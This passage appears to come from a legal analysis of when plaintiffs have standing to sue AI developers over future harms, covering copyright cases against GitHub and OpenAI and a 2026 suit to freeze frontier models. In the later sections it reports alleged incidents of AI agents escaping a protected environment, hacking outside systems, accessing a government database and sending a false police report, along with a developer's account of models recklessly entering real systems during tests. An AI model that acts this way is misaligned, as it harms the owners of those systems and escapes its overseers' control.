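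Otake quoted both "sufficient likelihood" and "certainly impending" but applied the second, stricter phrase. She did not discuss substantial risk, although the Supreme Court had accepted it as an alternative eleven years earlier. She also did not ask whether a graver harm can support standing at a lower probability, or mention *Baur*. *Baur* did not bind her, but Ninth Circuit decisions did, because that circuit covers Hawaii, and one of them had found standing for the farmers worried about salt in their water. Hunt would probably have lost under any of these tests, because he did not estimate any risk or connect one to himself. The omissions matter more for a later plaintiff who has such evidence and must explain why *Hunt* should not control the case.

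Otake let Hunt amend every claim except one under Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which concerns the duties of the state, not private companies. She warned that another failure to show standing might end the case. Hunt filed an amended complaint and again asked for an order stopping the use of AI in the state. On October 9 the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). The legal press does not seem to have reported a ruling on the amended complaint.

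### Doe v. GitHub

The programmers who sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022 made a much narrower complaint. They had published code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, under open-source licenses. These licenses let other people reuse the code, commonly on condition that they keep the author's name and copyright notice with it. GitHub and OpenAI trained Copilot, a tool that writes code from a user's prompts, on all the public code there. The programmers feared that Copilot would reproduce their work without the notices, and argued that this would violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 statute that forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as the author's name or the license terms.

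At first the programmers could not show that Copilot had reproduced any of their own code. Judge Jon Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore considered damages and an injunction separately in 2023, as the law firm Skadden explains in *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss Sheds Light* (2023). Following *TransUnion*, he held that the risk of future copying could not support damages without some additional concrete harm, but could support an injunction because the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code if it continued to operate. In *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024), he repeated that the pleadings had established "at least a substantial risk".

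By the time the case reached the Ninth Circuit, the programmers had better evidence. As Judge Eric Miller recounts in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), their latest complaint included examples of Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" copies of code written by the proposed class representatives. They also alleged that identical copying was becoming more likely as the model grew. In *Reply of Doe* (2025), they argued that they had already been injured and that they faced a substantial risk of another injury.

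The Ninth Circuit ruled on September 16, 2026. According to the court staff's summary, which is not part of the opinion, the judges found standing because the programmers "plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury". The decision is the most useful so far for anyone suing an AI developer over a future harm, because a federal appeals court accepted that a model's future output can injure an identifiable person. It applied the substantial-risk standard, which Otake had left out. Miller himself described the programmers as believing that Copilot "may" reproduce their code, the same word that had counted against Hunt.

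The programmers still lost on the DMCA claim. Miller held that Copilot creates new works that never contained the notices, so it does not "remove or alter" them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting the defendants, welcomed the result in its *Doe v. Github* (2026) but acknowledged that similarity between two pieces of code can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. The judges refused to consider a separate "input" theory, that the violation occurred during training, because the programmers had forfeited it. As in *NRDC*, the plaintiffs established a risk that the law did not forbid.

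### Raw Story v. OpenAI

The news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet made a similar claim about ChatGPT in New York, where they sued OpenAI in February 2024. They had published more than 400,000 articles and columns between them, and alleged that OpenAI had removed authors' names, titles and other copyright information from their articles before using them for training.

Judge Colleen McMahon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the suit that November (*Raw Story Order*, 2024). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024) reports that she rejected the claim for damages because she saw no concrete harm in removing the information unless OpenAI also disseminated the articles. Her reasoning resembles the treatment of the 6,332 people in *TransUnion* whose false flags had stayed in the company's files.

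She rejected the injunction for a different reason. The publishers had not plausibly alleged a substantial risk that ChatGPT would reproduce one of their articles. McMahon thought this unlikely given how much material the system was trained on, and the publishers' statistics on plagiarism concerned an earlier version. Outdated evidence is a problem for anyone suing over AI, because a developer may have replaced a model before a judge reads the evidence about it. McMahon's point about the amount of training material is weaker, because these publishers owned hundreds of thousands of articles, and ChatGPT is much more likely to reproduce at least one of them than any particular one. The objection in *Summers* to adding up small chances does not apply, because each publisher would be adding up the risks to its own articles, not the injuries of unnamed members.

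Other judges disagreed about whether the removal was an injury in itself. In 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, allowed a similar suit by The Intercept, another news site. The law firm Loeb & Loeb explains in *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that he found the harm to be of a kind long recognized in copyright suits, even though the DMCA right is fairly new.

The Second Circuit revived Raw Story's suit on December 4, 2026, by two votes to one. The majority relied on an injury that had already occurred. Judge Richard Wesley wrote that the publishers had plausibly alleged that OpenAI made unauthorized copies of their articles while removing the copyright information (Hamza Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). Raw Story's own report on the ruling (2026) gives the same account and adds that the court treated unauthorized reproduction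 as a traditionally recognized form of infringement. The publishers' two questions on appeal also did not concern the probability of future copying. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation (Raw Story Media)* lists one about whether the harm resembled a historical injury and another about obtaining evidence on how OpenAI had disseminated the articles.

Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, although he had questioned OpenAI's lawyer skeptically at the March hearing, according to *OpenAI faces skeptical Second Circuit panel in Raw Story Media appeal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). He argued that the publishers would have suffered the same harm whether or not the copyright information stayed attached. This is a serious objection, because the publishers sued over the removal, not the copying. The majority's answer depends on treating the copying as a step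 in the removal. The majority left "for another day" whether removal alone is an injury, and sent the case back so that the publishers could amend their complaint.

A publisher whose articles OpenAI has already copied does not need to show what ChatGPT will do in the future. The ruling therefore gives little help to plaintiffs whose claimed injury is an increased risk of harm, even though it comes from the court that decided *Baur*.

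### What separated the claims

Hunt warned of irreversible harm to a whole state and lost, while the programmers established standing over missing copyright notices, so the size of the feared harm does not explain these results. If the judges had applied the sliding scale from *Mountain States*, Hunt would have had to show a smaller probability of harm than the programmers, but he would still have needed some evidence for it.

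The plaintiffs who succeeded could name something of their own that the developer had already put into its system. They were plainly exposed to the risk, as NRDC's members were to ozone depletion. In a privacy suit described by the legal blog Inside Class Actions, users of Google's Gemini failed on this point because they listed sensitive information that Gemini "could have" accessed but did not identify any that it had. The judge also denied them standing to seek an injunction, partly because they could remove the risk by switching the feature off, an option the programmers did not have once their code was in the training data.

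Past copying strengthened the programmers' case but was not essential for an injunction, since Tigar had found a substantial risk in 2023, before they produced any examples of copying. The harm depended on other people prompting Copilot to write code, but that is the product's ordinary use. Predicting that people will use it that way takes much less guesswork than predicting whom the government will put under surveillance.

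The programmers' narrow injury also helps them show redressability. An order against GitHub and its partners could stop Copilot from reproducing their code, whatever other companies' models did. Hunt defined his injury as the effect of AI on Hawaii, so every competitor that stayed in the market weakened his claim that an order against OpenAI would help.

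## How the tests would treat AI accident and misuse claims now

The programmers who sued GitHub could point to their own code in Copilot's training data, but someone who fears an AI disaster usually has no comparable evidence. Two hypothetical claims show how the existing tests would apply to such a person. The first is an AI accident claim, over harm that neither the developer nor the user intended. The second is an AI misuse claim, over the risk that a third party uses an AI system to hurt people. The numbers in both are illustrations, not estimates of real risk.

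### The accident claim

Suppose a company releases a model that raises every US resident's lifetime risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and a group with 500,000 members sues for an injunction. The added risk is twice the industry's estimate in NRDC's case (1 in 200,000) and about 1.3 times EPA's (1 in 129,000). The harm is also more serious, since those estimates were for nonfatal skin cancer, so the group should have a stronger claim than NRDC on the sliding scale.

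*Summers* would be less of an obstacle, for the same reason as in NRDC's case. The model exposes every member to the risk, so the group could name any of them in an affidavit and rely on that person's own 1 in 100,000 risk.

The group should be more careful about multiplying. Its membership gives an expected toll of five deaths:

500,000 ÷ 100,000 = 5

If the members' risks were independent, as skin cancer risks roughly are, the chance of at least one death would be above 99%. But an AI accident might kill many people at once or nobody. If the whole risk came from a single event that would kill every resident, the expected number of deaths would still be five, while the chance that at least one member dies would be only 1 in 100,000. The D.C. Circuit could say that "two to four" of NRDC's members would develop cancer, but nobody could make a similar prediction about such an event. A larger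 membership would not raise the chance that a member dies.

A judge might also find 1 in 100,000 too small. Public Citizen's estimates for tire pressure began at 1 in 83,000, and the D.C. Circuit never said whether a reliable figure of that size would have been enough. Spread over an 80-year life, the group's figure comes to 1 in 8 million per year, which sounds trivial. The group could answer that a yearly average is misleading because the developer may replace the product within a year or two, and most of the danger falls in that period. But that period may be over before the judge rules.

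The group's larger problem is evidence. In NRDC's case, EPA's own expert had built the risk model, and the agency's and industry's estimates differed by less than a factor of two. Researchers can count skin cancers and measure ultraviolet light, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. An expert's estimate of the risk from this release would therefore rest mostly on judgment, and the company's expert could offer one a thousand times smaller. The court rejected the estimates of Public Citizen's statistician even though he had crash data.

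The group also has to isolate the increase in risk due to this one defendant. Suppose that without the release, users would turn to competing models that create 90% of the same risk. An injunction would then spare each member only the remaining tenth:

1/100,000 × 10% = 1 in 1 million

Traceability and redressability both depend on this smaller number, and a plaintiff would not establish it even by proving beyond doubt that advanced AI is dangerous.

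### The misuse claim

For the misuse claim, suppose someone has already decided to carry out an attack and is choosing an AI model to help. The plaintiff's risk depends on four steps, and the probability of each step is conditional on the earlier ones.

| Step | Probability | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker picks this company's model | 5% | 1 in 20 |
| The model gives help unavailable elsewhere | 10% | 1 in 200 |
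| The attack succeeds | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| The plaintiff is among the victims | 0.1% | 1 in 2 million |

The result is about one-fifteenth of the risk EPA estimated in NRDC's case. The small size of the risk is only part of why the claim is weak. With twenty such attackers, the plaintiff's risk would be about 1 in 100,000, the same as in the accident claim, but a court would probably still be more reluctant to hear the misuse claim.

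The first step, a criminal's choice, puts traceability in doubt because it is at least as hard to predict as the official decisions in *Clapper*. The 5% is a forecast about an unknown person's preferences, and no laboratory can measure it. Courts also worry that if a stranger's foreseeable crime were enough for standing, almost anyone could sue the maker of any product that criminals find useful.

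Plaintiffs can sometimes establish standing even when their injury depends on other people breaking the law. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court let states challenge a citizenship question on the census because it would predictably lead some households not to respond, even though refusing to respond is illegal. The states had evidence of how such households had behaved in the past. A misuse plaintiff with good records of how criminals had used a model could make a similar argument about the first step, that criminals would misuse it. She would still have trouble with the last step, showing that the attack would reach her. The states did not have this problem because any sufficiently large drop in the count would hurt them, whichever households caused it.

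### The comparison with stolen data

Courts have more experience with this problem in data-breach suits, where people sue a company that let hackers take their personal information. The feared harm, identity theft, also depends on a criminal's choice. *Legal and Economic Analysis of “Risk of Future Economic Harm” Theories* (Reinke, 2026) summarizes the law from a practicing lawyer's perspective. The Eleventh Circuit held in 2021 that a breach alone does not establish standing. The First Circuit held in 2023 that "an imminent and substantial risk of future misuse" can establish standing, at least to seek an injunction.

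The Second Circuit set out the usual factors in *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* (2021):

- whether someone deliberately targeted the data
- whether anyone has already misused part of the same data
- whether the data is sensitive enough to make identity theft likely, as a Social Security number is

The plaintiffs in *McMorris* lost because their employer had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet to its own staff, with no thief involved. By contrast, the Ninth Circuit found standing in *In re Zappos.com* (2018), where hackers had stolen the details of more than 24 million customers of an online shoe store and some customers had reported fraud.

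Applying the factors to the table above shows why a typical misuse claim is so much weaker than a data-theft claim. A data thief has already chosen to commit a crime and already has the plaintiff's details, so the first and last steps are close to certain. Setting both to 100% raises the invented risk from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 100. The misuse plaintiffs most likely to succeed are therefore those an attacker has already singled out, such as a hospital whose network someone has probed using a particular model. A member of the public who fears an engineered virus has no evidence of being singled out.

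Reinke explains that plaintiffs in several large data-breach cases now ask for the cost of years of identity protection for everyone affected. Even when a data-breach claim is otherwise good, *TransUnion* largely rules out this request because it seeks damages based on risk.

### Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic

A real suit now combines both kinds of claim. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, which lost the tire case. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

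In Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits allege that frontier models, the most capable ones, could enable cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also allege that the companies have no reliable way to control these systems and are close to building AI that improves itself without human help, with human extinction among the possible results. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

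- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves
- the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- the deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers
- the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

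Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to Reuters (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had filed a response in court by the following day.

### How the evidence would fare in federal court

The nonprofits rely heavily on the developers' own warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. He was talking about the whole future of AI, and he did not say how much of the danger comes from Anthropic or from any particular release. If a court nevertheless read his estimate as each resident's risk of death, the risk would be 25,000 times the figure in the accident claim and would satisfy any test.

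The comparison with *Baur* is therefore only partly helpful. USDA had acknowledged a specific route by which infected beef could reach the plaintiff, while a chief executive's forecast identifies none. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. also quote a filing for Anthropic's planned share offering, which said that a catastrophic incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. The filing deserves more weight than an interview because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Still, companies write the risk sections of such filings to list what could go wrong, and the quoted passage concerns the size of a disaster, not its probability.

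The incidents of 2026 are better evidence because they show how an accident can happen. The nonprofits allege that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. They also allege that other agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's own account of four break-ins is close to the kind of admission that helped Baur. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Anthropic's models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation, but Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their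 tasks recklessly.

The companies would probably cite *Lyons* and argue that one break-in does not show that the same victim will suffer another, just as one chokehold did not. Anthropic also did not intend to connect its tests to the internet, which makes the incidents look more like an officer breaking the rules than like USDA's decision to allow the sale of downed cattle. The nonprofits could reply that building and testing such models is deliberate policy, and that repeated escapes at several companies make another one predictable. This reply is persuasive for organizations whose systems are likely targets, but much weaker for a resident who fears extinction, because unauthorized access to a database is far removed from a death.

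Courts disagree about how much it matters that everyone shares the danger. Judge Otake wanted Hunt to show that AI would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. The Supreme Court warned in *United States v. SCRAP* (1973) that if widespread injury defeated standing, nobody could challenge the most harmful government actions. *Baur* is consistent with that warning, and the reasoning applies easily to an AI disaster, since each death would be an injury to the person who died, however many others died too. A plaintiff still has to prove a risk to herself, and Hunt's complaint was weakest on that point.

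The nonprofits sued five leading developers together, which reduces the problem of competitors carrying on but does not remove it, because companies abroad would be outside the order and models that anyone can download would remain in use. OpenAI has already raised a version of this point. After Florida asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, a spokesperson called for policies covering "the entire AI industry – not just one company", Claims Journal reports. Some of the industry's chief executives have supported slowing development so that safety measures can catch up, according to Swenson. If they are right that a delay would help, an order against five of the largest developers could reduce the risk even if others continued, and *Massachusetts v. EPA* supports treating a partial reduction as enough.

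OpenAI also said after Florida's filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. Courts judge standing as of the day a suit begins, so anyone who sued during the pause would have to show that OpenAI was likely to resume training in a dangerous way. A plaintiff who sued before the pause would be in a stronger position, because a defendant usually cannot end a case by voluntarily stopping the challenged conduct.

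### Suing an agency instead

A suit against a federal agency would largely avoid the problem that an order against one company doesn't bind its competitors, because a federal safety rule could cover every company that offers models in the United States. Suppose Congress ordered an agency to limit the risk from AI systems and the agency adopted a weak rule. Residents could challenge the rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suits against federal agencies. They could point to a statute that identified the danger, as Justice Kennedy had looked for in *Summers*. If the statute also gave them a procedural right, the test for redressability would be looser.

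The agency would probably have published a risk estimate to justify its rule, and plaintiffs could use that estimate against it. *Mountain States* and NRDC's case both depended on government figures. Both were suits against agencies, as were *Baur* and *Monsanto*, so plaintiffs suing a company cannot assume that the same reasoning will apply.

Traceability is harder to show against an agency, because the developer's conduct comes between the rule and the harm, and *Lujan* requires more evidence in that situation. The plaintiffs would also have to measure how much safer a stricter rule would make them, which Public Citizen failed to do. No such statute currently exists. Congress has stopped short of regulating the technology, as Swenson notes, although the Democrats who won control of Congress in November 2026 stress the need to regulate it.

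A plaintiff who wants information can establish standing more easily. A nonprofit sued the Trump administration in federal court in Washington for withholding information about its oversight of frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The government's refusal to release records that a statute entitles someone to see is itself an injury, so the requester does not have to prove any risk from AI.

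### State courts and removal

Article III does not bind state courts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO Inc. v. Kadish* (1989), so each state sets its own rules on who may sue. Hunt's claims rested almost entirely on state law, so he could have filed them in a Hawaii court, where the standing rules are looser, according to Otake.

California's rules are in some ways stricter. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and since voters amended it in 2004, a private plaintiff must have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the practice. Fear of a future catastrophe does not meet that requirement, however likely the catastrophe is. The California Supreme Court held in *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009) that an organization must have a loss of its own and cannot rely on its members' losses, so the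 500,000 members in the accident claim would not help it establish standing.

The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models, which could be enough for standing. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the same court let a doctors' group sue over staff time it spent responding to an insurer's policy. The spending had to serve the group's existing mission and be separate from the cost of the lawsuit. The Alliance for Secure AI may have trouble showing a diversion, since work on AI risk is presumably what it exists to do. Public Citizen, which works on many other subjects, may find it easier.

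Federal courts are less receptive to this argument. The Supreme Court held in the mifepristone case that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something it opposes. Because the California statute uses the federal phrase "injury in fact", the companies could argue that California should now follow the stricter federal view, though the state court does not have to agree.

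Governments avoid most of these difficulties. California's attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything, and other states have similar powers under their own consumer laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Claims Journal. They want an order barring self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

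A company sued in state court can sometimes move the case to federal court, which is called removal. For state-law claims, the usual basis is that the opposing parties come from different states. A company generally cannot use this basis in its home state once the plaintiffs have served it with the complaint. This limit would apply in California to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all have their headquarters there. They could argue instead that the case depends on federal law, perhaps because hacking is also a federal crime, but a passing reference to a federal statute would not be enough.

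If the developers removed the case to federal court, they would also have to show that the nonprofits have standing, because the party that wants a case in federal court must establish the court's jurisdiction. If the nonprofits lacked standing, the judge would have to send the suit back to state court rather than dismiss it as Otake dismissed Hunt's. The Ninth Circuit held in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016) that federal law requires this, and the nonprofits would resume their case in San Francisco.
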